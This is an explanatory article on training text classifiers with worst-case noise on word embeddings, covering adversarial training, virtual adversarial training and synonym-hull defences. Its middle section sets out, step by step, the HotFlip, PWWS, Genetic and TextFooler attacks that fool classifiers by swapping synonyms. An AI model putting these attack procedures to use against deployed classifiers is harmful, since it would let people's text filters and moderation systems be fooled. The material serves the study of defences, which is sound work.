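# Virtual adversarial examples in word-embedding space: training text models on worst-case noise and on convex hulls of synonyms

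## What is a virtual adversarial example, and how does it differ from an attack on words?

A virtual adversarial example is an artificial input to a text model, made of word vectors instead of words. A training algorithm takes a real sentence, looks up the model's vector for each word, and shifts those vectors in a direction that makes the model's prediction worse. The shifted vectors usually match no word in the vocabulary, so the example can't be written as text, but the model can still process it and learn from it. Researchers train on such examples to make text classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, or to protect them from attackers who change a classifier's output by swapping a few words for synonyms.

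The idea came to text from image recognition. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can make a neural network misclassify it by changing every number by an amount too small for a person to notice. By contrast, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that readers can perceive every change to a text, and that one new word can drastically alter its meaning.

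### From words to class probabilities

The example here is a sentence from a film review: "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors." Alzantot and colleagues took the review from IMDB, a collection of 25,000 training and 25,000 test film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative".

A classifier first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary lists $K$ tokens, and token $k$ corresponds to a one-hot vector of $K$ numbers, all zero except for a 1 in place $k$. The embedding matrix $V$ has one column of $D$ real numbers for each token. Multiplying $V$ by a one-hot vector picks out that token's column, which is its word embedding. In *FreeLB*, a method of training on noisy embeddings, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write $Z = [z_1, \dots, z_n]$ for the sequence of one-hot vectors and $X = VZ$ for the sequence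 of embeddings. The rest of the network, $f_\theta$, turns $X$ into class probabilities. It computes one score per class, exponentiates the scores, and divides each exponential by the sum of them all (the softmax function). The classifier that Alzantot's team trained, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), gave the review above a 78% probability of being "negative".

One-hot vectors don't allow small changes to a word. Replacing "terrible" with either "horrific" or "wonderful" changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so both swaps move the vector the same distance, $\sqrt{2}$. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore applies the perturbation to the embeddings instead. Each embedding in its IMDB model has 256 coordinates, and an algorithm can add 0.01 to any of them, although the shifted vector no longer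 corresponds to a word. The algorithm can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates, which gives the direction in which a small shift increases the loss most.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the average loss on the training data. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The model gives the film review's correct label, "negative", a probability of 78%, so the loss is 0.25.

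Adversarial training replaces each example with the worst version of it that some rule allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down for images as a min-max problem. For embeddings it becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

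Here $\theta$ denotes all the model's parameters, including the embedding matrix. The pair $(Z, y)$ is a text and its correct label, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The text's sequence of embeddings is $X = VZ$, $\delta$ is a perturbation with one vector for each token, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximisation ("max") holds $\theta$ fixed and finds the $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation ("min") holds that $\delta$ fixed and changes $\theta$ to lower the loss at that $\delta$. Training alternates between the two steps on each batch.

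A virtual example differs from an attack on words in the choice of $\mathcal{S}$. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains only perturbations that move each embedding exactly onto the embedding of a synonym, then the set is finite and every perturbation in it produces a real text. FreeLB and related methods instead use a norm ball, which contains every $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$. Other methods let each embedding move anywhere in the convex hull of its synonyms, that is, to any weighted average of their embeddings. Both regions are continuous, so a gradient can guide the search through them, and almost every point in them is virtual.

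The formula also guarantees that if the inner maximum is small for a text, no perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model on that text. This protects against a real attack only if the attack lies inside $\mathcal{S}$ and the search has found something close to the true maximum. Gradient steps can stop at a lower local peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found peaks with very similar loss values, which suggests that the search was not missing much higher ones. This is good evidence for classifiers of small images, but it does not establish that the search is as reliable for text.

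### Where attackers get their synonyms

A discrete attack changes the actual words of a text and needs a list of permitted replacements. In the usual scheme, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, the attacker chooses a position in the text and replaces the word there with a member of its synonym set, which also contains the word itself. The number of possible versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. If eight of the twelve words in the film review have eight synonyms each, there are $9^8$ versions of it, about 43 million.

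Attackers can look up synonyms in WordNet, a large lexical database of English, or take a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary embeddings are a poor guide to synonyms because they place words that occur in similar contexts close together, and antonyms occur in similar contexts. In the GloVe embeddings, the closest neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive". *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) introduced a correction that two well-known attacks use. It adjusts existing word vectors to reduce a loss with three terms, each based on cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors). The first term penalises antonyms whose vectors are less than a right angle apart. The second penalises any distance between synonyms. The third penalises words that were originally neighbours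 for moving apart, so that the rest of the space keeps its shape. The 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs came from WordNet and a database of paraphrases.

After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms are gone, but "afford" is a verb and would make most sentences ungrammatical if it replaced "expensive", so the attacks add filters for grammar and context. The attacker chooses the synonym sets, and Li and colleagues object that many defences assume knowledge of them, even though defenders can't dictate them in practice.

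### Four attacks that replace words

**HotFlip** uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed it mainly for changing single characters and then adapted it to words. It is a white-box attack: the attacker must hold the model and its parameters. Replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ subtracts 1 from one entry of the one-hot vector $z_i$ and adds 1 to another, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

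$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^{(a)}} = (v_b - v_a)\cdot g_i$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the embeddings of the two words and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$. The right-hand side follows from the chain rule, and it shows how close HotFlip is to embedding noise. Both use $g_i$. Noise moves the embedding of "terrible" straight along $g_i$, whereas HotFlip looks for a real word whose embedding lies far in that direction.

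One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for all positions and all words. To make several swaps, HotFlip runs a beam search, which keeps the few best partial solutions, recomputes the gradient after each swap and adds up the estimates. At word level, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words shared a part of speech. They also excluded stop words ("the", "of") and other forms of the same word. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the same gradient formula to whole words under similar constraints. The estimate can be inaccurate because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and a swap moves beyond them. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that the estimate often misses the worst case for this reason.

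**PWWS** (probability weighted word saliency) needs no gradients. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) assumes a black-box setting, in which the attacker submits texts and receives class probabilities.

1. For each word $w_i$, collect its WordNet synonyms. For a name of a person, place or organisation, add a name of the same type that is frequent in texts of other classes.
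2. Try each candidate in the original text and keep the one that lowers the probability of the correct label most. Call that drop $\Delta P_i$.
3. Measure the word's saliency $S_i$: the drop in the same probability when an "unknown word" token takes the place of $w_i$.
4. Score each word by $\mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$ and sort the words from highest to lowest.
5. Make the replacements in that order until the predicted label changes.

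In the film review, the three occurrences of "terrible" would presumably rank near the top. The order depends largely on $\Delta P_i$, and less on saliency than the method's name suggests. Saliencies within one text differ by at most 1, so after the softmax one word can outweigh another by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. PWWS also chooses both the order and the replacements using the original text, so it does not account for how one swap changes the effect of the next.

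**The Genetic attack** of Alzantot and colleagues explores combinations of swaps, and it too uses only class probabilities. Its basic operation, Perturb, picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping articles and prepositions. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted GloVe space and discards any more than 0.5 away. A language model, which scores how well a word fits its context, cuts the list to four. Perturb then queries the classifier with each and keeps the word that gives the attacker's target label the highest probability.

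The attack calls Perturb 60 times on the original text to create a population of variants. If the best variant receives the target label, the search ends. Otherwise that variant passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 children fill the remaining places. To make a child, the algorithm draws two parents, favouring those with a high target probability, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. This crossover can combine one variant's change to the first "terrible" with another's change to the third. The algorithm then mutates the child by calling Perturb again. The attack stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded. On the film review it found "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors", along with "regarded" for "considered" and "youngsters" for "kids" later in the text. The classifier then assigned a probability of 59.8% to "positive".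 *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of such attacks, reproduces this one with the same population size, number of generations and candidate limits.

**TextFooler** is another greedy attack, and it is black-box with access to the model's probabilities. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) rank words by how far the probability of the correct label falls when each is deleted. If the deletion changes the predicted label, they add the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. Starting with the most important word, TextFooler collects up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and drops those with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, compares the new sentence with the old one using a separate network that encodes sentences as vectors, and discards candidates below a similarity threshold.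 If any remaining candidate changes the predicted label, the attack ends with the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning. Otherwise, TextFooler keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence and moves to the next word, leaving earlier replacements in place.

The published results below come from LSTM classifiers on IMDB, except for those from HotFlip. Its word-level test used a convolutional network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews.

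| Attack | Access | Source of replacements | Result | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (Ebrahimi and colleagues) | Parameters and gradients | Embeddings with cosine above 0.8 | Fools the model on 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly | One or two |
| PWWS (Ren and colleagues) | Class probabilities | WordNet, similar names | Accuracy falls from 84.9% to 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Genetic (Alzantot and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Counter-fitted neighbours, language model | Succeeds on 97% of correctly classified reviews | 14.7% |
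| TextFooler (Jin and colleagues) | Class probabilities | Counter-fitted neighbours, sentence similarity | Accuracy falls from 89.8% to 0.3% | 5.1% |

These rows can't be used to rank the attacks, because the classifiers, synonym lists and limits all differ. HotFlip's 2% reflects very strict rules about which words may change, and it produced just 41 examples. Results also depend on the task. On AG News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles in four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology), PWWS lowered a convolutional network's accuracy only from 90.6% to 56.7%. SNLI consists of 570,000 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The Genetic attack had a 70% success rate on SNLI, where the sentences are so short that it has few words to change.

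None of the attacks is certain to preserve the label. When Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, 92.3% of the answers agreed with the original sentiment. Zhu and colleagues work with embeddings partly because it remains unclear how to build altered texts that keep their labels when there are no human judges to check them. Adding small noise to embeddings does not fully solve the problem, because it assumes, without checking, that a small enough shift leaves the meaning unchanged.

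Speed is the other reason. The Genetic attack took an average of 43.5 seconds for each successful IMDB example on one graphics processor of the time. At that rate, a single pass over the 25,000 training reviews would take more than twelve days, and the inner maximisation needs new examples whenever the parameters change. Alzantot and colleagues instead generated 1,000 adversarial reviews once, against the finished model, added them to the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified those 1,000 almost perfectly but was no more robust to new attacks. A gradient step on the embeddings takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so an algorithm can repeat the search for every batch.

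### Two meanings of "virtual"

The literature uses the word "virtual" for two different things, which are easiest to confuse in Takeru Miyato's work. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), the label is virtual. The method, VAT, uses the model's own current output in place of a correct label, and training penalises any large change in that output under a worst-case perturbation. The experiments used images, where the perturbed input is still an image that anyone could look at.

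In FreeLB, Zhu and colleagues call their adversarial examples "virtual" because the perturbed embeddings correspond to no text. The term applies only to the input, since the loss still compares the prediction with the annotator's label. *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (DNE; Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses "virtual sentences" in the same sense, for sequences of points from the hulls around the words. Ebrahimi and colleagues called inputs of this kind "pseudo-adversarial examples".

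Suppose that noise on the film review's embeddings lowered the probability of "negative" from 78% to 40.2%, as the Genetic attack did by changing words. FreeLB's loss would be the cross-entropy against the label "negative", which is 0.91. VAT would instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs before and after the noise, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This is 0.30, regardless of the annotator's label. When Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied VAT to text, their examples were virtual in both senses, since the inputs were perturbed embeddings and the model supplied the targets. Because the targets came from the model, they could also train on IMDB's 50,000 additional unlabeled reviews.

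In what follows, a virtual adversarial example is one whose input is virtual. "Virtual adversarial training", or VAT, keeps Miyato's meaning.

### Accuracy and defence are separate aims

The first text methods were designed to improve performance on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. Miyato and colleagues proposed theirs only as regularisation, a means of keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely, because a perturbed embedding maps to no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues likewise put security aside and asked whether adversarial training improves results on unaltered text. In image recognition it tends to make results on unaltered images worse, and they cite drops in accuracy of as much as 10% and 15% on two standard image collections. Their main test was GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks, including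 judging whether a sentence is grammatical and recognising paraphrases.

DNE and ASCC, the hull method of Dong and colleagues, have the other aim, which is to make predictions withstand synonym replacement. The main measure is therefore robust accuracy, the accuracy on test texts altered by an attack such as PWWS or the Genetic attack, while clean accuracy, on unaltered texts, is something to preserve. Success at one aim is only weak evidence of success at the other.

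Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than one confined to text, because it can make changes that no text allows. This is true of the kinds of change it can make, but its noise may not cover every change available to an attacker. A ball of small radius around the embedding of "terrible" contains countless points that no attacker can use, and it may still leave out the embedding of "horrific", which an attacker can use. The counter-fitted vectors that an attacker uses to identify the two words as neighbours are independent of the embeddings inside the target model, where the words may lie far apart. Dong and colleagues also argue that the ball is not inclusive enough. They propose the convex hull of a word's synonyms, which by construction contains every synonym on the defender's list, but covers only those synonyms.

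## How does worst-case noise on embeddings train a classifier?

Miyato and colleagues' text method uses a single gradient calculation to find the noise, then trains the classifier on both clean and noisy embeddings. It has two versions: adversarial training, which needs labels, and virtual adversarial training (VAT), which works without them.

Both versions join the embeddings of a text end to end into one long vector, $s$, and add a perturbation $r$ with the same number of coordinates. An average IMDB review has 239 words and each embedding has 256 coordinates, so $s$ has about 61,000 coordinates. The radius $\epsilon$ limits the length of $r$ as a whole, so the algorithm can concentrate most of the perturbation on a few influential words and barely change the rest.

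### Fixing the scale of the embeddings

A noise radius means little unless the embeddings keep their scale. The embeddings are model parameters, so training could make them larger. If every embedding grows tenfold while the next layer's weights shrink tenfold, the predictions on clean text stay the same, but noise of length $\epsilon$ has only a tenth of its former effect. The classifier could lower its loss on noisy inputs this way without learning anything about language.

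To close this escape route, Miyato and colleagues replace each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

Here $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts, and the squares, root and division apply to each coordinate separately. Each coordinate now has mean 0 and variance 1 across all word occurrences in the training set. The model can still shrink the weights of its next layer, but that reduces the effect of the embeddings and the noise equally.

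The noise is also small compared with the normalised embeddings. A typical embedding has length $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and the vector for a 239-word review has length of about 247. Miyato and colleagues found that $\epsilon = 5.0$ worked very well for both versions on IMDB. Noise of that size is 2% of the length of the review's vector and shifts a typical word by roughly 0.3.

Normalising the embeddings did not improve accuracy by itself. Without adversarial noise, the IMDB classifier had an error rate of 7.33% with ordinary embeddings and 7.39% with normalised ones.

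### A single step against the correct label

Finding the exact worst perturbation is intractable for a neural network. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had already met this problem with images, and their solution was to treat the model as linear near the input:

$$\log p(y \mid s + r; \hat\theta) \approx \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_{s} \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

The hat on $\hat\theta$ marks the current parameters, which stay fixed during this calculation. Of all the vectors no longer than $\epsilon$, the one that makes $g \cdot r$ smallest points directly away from $g$:

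$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

The minus sign appears because $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability, which is the negative of the loss, so a step against $g$ increases the loss. Each word's embedding moves in proportion to the gradient at that word. If "terrible" affects the prediction more than "movie" does, its embedding moves further.

The adversarial loss is the average cross-entropy at the shifted points, over $N$ labeled texts:

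$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid s_n + r_{\text{adv},n}; \theta)$$

Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary loss on the clean texts. The classifier therefore also learns from unaltered reviews, whereas the pure min-max problem contains only the worst cases. When the algorithm updates $\theta$, it treats $r_{\text{adv}}$ as a constant, even though the worst case depends on $\theta$.

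A classifier with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let its score be $w \cdot s$ with $w = (2, -1)$, and let the probability of "positive" be $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot s})$. For the input $s = (1, 0.5)$, whose correct label is "positive", the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so $p = 0.818$ and the loss is 0.201.

The gradient of the log-probability is $(1-p)\,w = (0.365, -0.182)$. It points along $w$, whose length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the step is

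$$r_{\text{adv}} = -0.5 \cdot \frac{(2, -1)}{2.236} = (-0.447,\ 0.224)$$

and the input moves to $(0.553, 0.724)$. The score falls by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert = 1.118$ to 0.382, $p$ falls to 0.594, and the loss rises to 0.520. No other shift of length 0.5 does more damage, because the score really is linear here. The linear estimate of the loss is still off: it predicts 0.405. In a deep network the direction can be wrong as well, which is why FreeLB takes several smaller steps.

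The same example shows how scaling up the embeddings could make the noise matter less. With $s = (10, 5)$ and $w = (0.2, -0.1)$, the score is again 1.5, but the worst step of length 0.5 lowers it only to 1.388 and raises the loss only to 0.223.

The input $s$ lies 0.67 from the decision boundary, the line on which the score is zero. One gradient step on the clean loss, with a learning rate of 1, changes $w$ to $(2.18, -0.91)$ and increases this distance to 0.73. The same step on the adversarial loss, which is computed on the noisy input, gives $w = (2.22, -0.71)$ and a distance of 0.80. The adversarial step increases the distance more because the noisy input has a larger error and lies nearer the boundary.

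Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary, ordinary training can reduce the loss just by making $w$ longer, which raises the score and the model's confidence without moving the boundary. With worst-case noise, the score is $w \cdot s - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so a longer $w$ helps only if the example is more than $\epsilon$ from the boundary. If it is closer, training has to turn or shift the boundary to reduce the loss.

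### VAT finds the same axis without a label

Written out, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that VAT maximises is

$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\big[p(\cdot \mid s; \hat\theta)\,\big\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid s + r; \hat\theta)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid s; \hat\theta) \log \frac{p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)}{p(y \mid s + r; \hat\theta)}$$

The linear method fails on this function. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $r = 0$, so $D$ has a minimum there and its gradient vanishes. Differentiating confirms it:

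$$\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=0} = -\sum_y p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)\, \frac{\nabla_s\, p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)}{p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)} = -\nabla_s \sum_y p(y \mid s; \hat\theta) = -\nabla_s 1 = 0$$

The direction of greatest change must come from the next term of the expansion, which contains the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of $D$ at zero (the Hessian):

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

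The eigenvectors of $H$ are the directions that $H$ only stretches, and each eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If $r$ has components $c_i$ along the eigenvectors $u_i$, then $r^\top H r = \sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$. For an $r$ of fixed length, this sum is greatest when $r$ lies entirely along $u_1$, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The perturbation is therefore approximately $\epsilon u_1$, and the divergence it causes is $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_1$.

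Computing $u_1$ directly is infeasible. For an average IMDB review, $H$ has 3.7 billion entries, and the computation needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of coordinates. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) avoids this computation with two standard approximations.

Power iteration finds the top eigenvector of $H$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by $H$. It starts from a random unit vector $d = \sum_i c_i u_i$. Multiplying by $H$ gives $\sum_i \lambda_i c_i u_i$, in which the component along $u_1$ has grown the most. The algorithm then rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The vector converges to the axis of $u_1$ unless the random start was exactly perpendicular to it.

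A finite difference supplies the product $Hd$ without the matrix. The second derivative along $d$ is the rate at which the gradient changes in that direction, so for a very small number $\xi$,

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=\xi d} - \nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=0}}{\xi} = \frac{\nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r=\xi d}}{\xi}$$

The vanishing gradient, which ruled out the linear method, here removes a term. Rescaling makes the division by $\xi$ irrelevant too. With one round of power iteration the whole procedure reduces to

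$$r_{\text{v-adv}} = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_r D(r)\big|_{r = \xi d}$$

The algorithm adds a small random perturbation to the embeddings, computes the direction that would then move the output away from its original value fastest, and takes a step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction. The VAT loss is the KL divergence between the original output and the output after this step, averaged over labeled and unlabeled texts.

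During the update, the original prediction and the perturbation stay fixed. Miyato and colleagues also tried differentiating through the perturbation, but it changed so erratically with the parameters that the regularisation stopped working. VAT needs at most three forward and three backward passes per batch.

Using more than one round of power iteration did not reduce the error in experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Miyato and colleagues measured errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25% with one, two and four rounds, and concluded that the largest eigenvalue must be far above the second. They warned that this might not hold for other models and data.

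For a two-class task such as IMDB, a single multiplication by $H$ is guaranteed to give the right axis. If $z$ is the difference between the two class scores, then $H = p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top$, whatever network computes $z$, and this matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue. With $C$ classes there are at most $C - 1$ nonzero eigenvalues, and one multiplication may return a mixture of several directions.

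In the two-input example, $\nabla z = w$ and

$$H = p(1-p)\,w w^\top = 0.149 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The adversarial step follows the top eigenvector of $H$, which lies along $w$ and has eigenvalue $0.149 \cdot 5 = 0.746$. The random starting vector $d$ determines the sign of the step, since $Hd = 0.149\,(w \cdot d)\,w$. Starting from $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ gives $w \cdot d = 0.4$, so the step goes along $w$, towards a more confident "positive". Starting from $(-0.6, -0.8)$ reverses the step.

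| Input | Score | Probability of "positive" | Loss for "positive" | KL divergence from the original output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, unperturbed | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0 |
| Step of 0.5 against $w$ | 0.382 | 0.594 | 0.520 | 0.115 |
| Step of 0.5 along $w$ | 2.618 | 0.932 | 0.070 | 0.073 |

The step against $w$ is the true maximum, but the quadratic approximation gives 0.093 for both steps, so VAT takes the weaker one about half of the time.

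This matters less than it might seem, because VAT trains the output to stay the same in both directions. If the probability has dropped to 0.594, training raises it back towards 0.818, and if it has risen to 0.932, training lowers it. Adversarial training would raise both towards 1. VAT can't correct a wrong prediction, since its target is the model's own prediction. It makes the prediction change more slowly around the text, and the classifier has to learn the right answer from the labels.

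For a linear classifier of this kind, the VAT penalty is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$. This resembles weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, except that the factor $p(1-p)$ makes it strongest where the predicted probability is near 1/2. VAT thus discourages abrupt changes in the prediction where there are many examples. With unlabeled data, this tends to move the decision boundary out of dense clusters of texts and into the gaps between them. The formula also implies that for small noise, doubling $\epsilon$ has the same effect as quadrupling the weight of the VAT loss, so Miyato and colleagues fixed that weight at 1 in their image experiments and tuned only $\epsilon$.

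### Results on five collections of text

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM with 1,024 hidden units. They first trained it as a language model, to predict the next word, on the labeled and unlabeled texts of each collection, then trained it to classify. The baseline also had this pretraining and dropout on the embeddings, a regulariser that sets random coordinates to zero. It was a demanding comparison because it had already benefited from the unlabeled texts.

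The collections besides IMDB were Elec (Amazon reviews of electronics), RCV1 (Reuters news articles in 55 topics), Rotten Tomatoes (snippets of film reviews, averaging 20 words) and DBpedia (Wikipedia pages in 14 categories). The dropout rate and $\epsilon$ were tuned for each method on held-out training texts. The table gives the percentage of test texts each classifier got wrong.

| Training | IMDB | Elec | RCV1 | Rotten Tomatoes | DBpedia |
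|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39 | 6.24 | 7.40 | 17.9 | 0.90 |
| Random noise, labeled texts | 7.20 | – | – | – | 0.85 |
| Random noise, labeled and unlabeled texts | 6.78 | – | – | – | – |
| Adversarial | 6.21 | 5.61 | 7.12 | 16.8 | 0.79 |
| VAT | 5.91 | 5.54 | 7.05 | 19.1 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial and VAT | 6.09 | 5.40 | 6.97 | 16.6 | – |

On IMDB, VAT reduced the baseline's roughly 1,850 mistakes by 370. This matched the best published error rate, 5.94%, which came from a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads each text forwards and backwards. The improvements on RCV1 and DBpedia were much smaller in absolute terms, although the baseline's error rate on DBpedia was already low.

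The 50,000 unlabeled reviews are a plausible reason that VAT beat adversarial training on IMDB. A better choice of direction is an unlikely reason, because with two classes both methods move a labeled review along the same axis. In the learning curves, adversarial training eventually overfitted even the task of resisting noise, since it applied noise only around the labeled reviews, while VAT kept its loss on the test reviews low. DBpedia complicates this explanation a little, because VAT still did better there without any unlabeled texts, but only by 0.03 percentage points, or about 21 of 70,000 pages.

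On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT had a higher error rate than the baseline (19.1% versus 17.9%). Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labels were too few and the labeled sentences too short, so the VAT loss on unlabeled texts outweighed the supervised loss and training favored resistance to noise over correct classification. This is credible because there were only 9,596 labeled snippets against 7.9 million unlabeled Amazon reviews, and each training step used 64 examples for the supervised loss and 512 for the VAT loss. A classifier that gives every text the same output has a VAT loss of zero, so only the labels keep training from moving toward that solution. Adding the adversarial loss, which depends on labels, reduced the error to 16.6%, the lowest of all the variants.

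The failure does not seem to be inherent in VAT. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reimplemented both methods to compare with their own, which directs the noise towards existing words. On Rotten Tomatoes, the error rate was 17.36% for their baseline, 15.84% for adversarial training and 14.26% for VAT. They stopped training when performance on held-out texts peaked, whereas the original experiments ran for a fixed number of steps. Early stopping could have ended training before the VAT loss became dominant, although Sato and colleagues did not test this.

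Their other results mostly agree with the originals. On IMDB, the error rates were 7.05% for the baseline, 6.12% for adversarial training and 5.69% for VAT. They also trained a model to mark ungrammatical words in essays by learners of English, a task with no large unlabeled collection. Adversarial training raised the model's score from 39.21 to 42.28, on a 100-point scale that rewards precision more than coverage, and VAT raised it to 41.81. VAT no longer beat adversarial training on this task, as one would expect if its lead on IMDB came from the unlabeled texts.

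The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In public code that reproduces the IMDB experiments of Miyato and colleagues with a different software library, the baseline error is only 6.62%. Adversarial training lowers it to 6.35%, a gain of 0.27 percentage points compared with 1.18 in the original experiments. VAT lowers it to 5.82%, a gain of 0.80. The code's documentation also lists an error of 6.40% for a TensorFlow implementation of VAT, well above the published 5.91%. On this evidence, VAT does reduce error on IMDB, but the amount depends on details of training, and adversarial training on labeled texts alone may help only slightly.

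Pretraining the language model with the reproduction code takes about 30 hours. Training the classifier on one GPU then takes about six hours with adversarial noise or about eight with VAT.

### Why random noise does less

Adding random noise to a model's inputs is a much older way to regularise it, and it needs no gradient. Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. They argue that the two differ because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

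We can calculate how close a random direction is to perpendicular to the gradient by rotating the coordinate axes until the gradient points along the first one. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and a random unit vector is then the vector's first coordinate. The squares of the $n$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages $1/n$. A typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For an average IMDB review, $n = 239 \times 256 = 61{,}184$, and the cosine is about 0.004.

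To first order, random noise changes the loss by about 0.4% as much as an adversarial step of the same length, and is equally likely to raise or lower it. The two-input example can't show this because the typical cosine in two dimensions is 0.71.

Over many random draws the rises and falls cancel, leaving only the effect of curvature. Random noise of length $\epsilon$ causes an average KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the mean eigenvalue of the divergence's Hessian, whereas VAT's step causes $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2$ times the largest eigenvalue. For a two-class model only one eigenvalue is nonzero, so the mean is the largest divided by the number of eigenvalues, $n$, which is about 61,000 for an average review.

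In their IMDB experiments, Miyato and colleagues also trained models with scaled Gaussian noise on each embedding in place of the adversarial perturbations. Every adversarial method beat every random one. In the closest comparisons, adversarial perturbations gave an error rate of 6.21% against 7.20% for random noise on labeled texts, and 5.91% against 6.78% with unlabeled texts added. Sato and colleagues also found lower error rates with adversarial perturbations in the same two settings, with 6.12% against 6.74% and 5.69% against 6.44%.

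But random noise was more useful than expected from the geometry. With unlabeled texts, it lowered the error rate by 0.61 percentage points, about two-fifths of the reduction from VAT. The factors of 250 and 61,000 apply only to small perturbations of equal length, and Gaussian noise on every embedding can be longer in total than the adversarial step. Larger noise can also reach parts of the space where the quadratic approximation fails.

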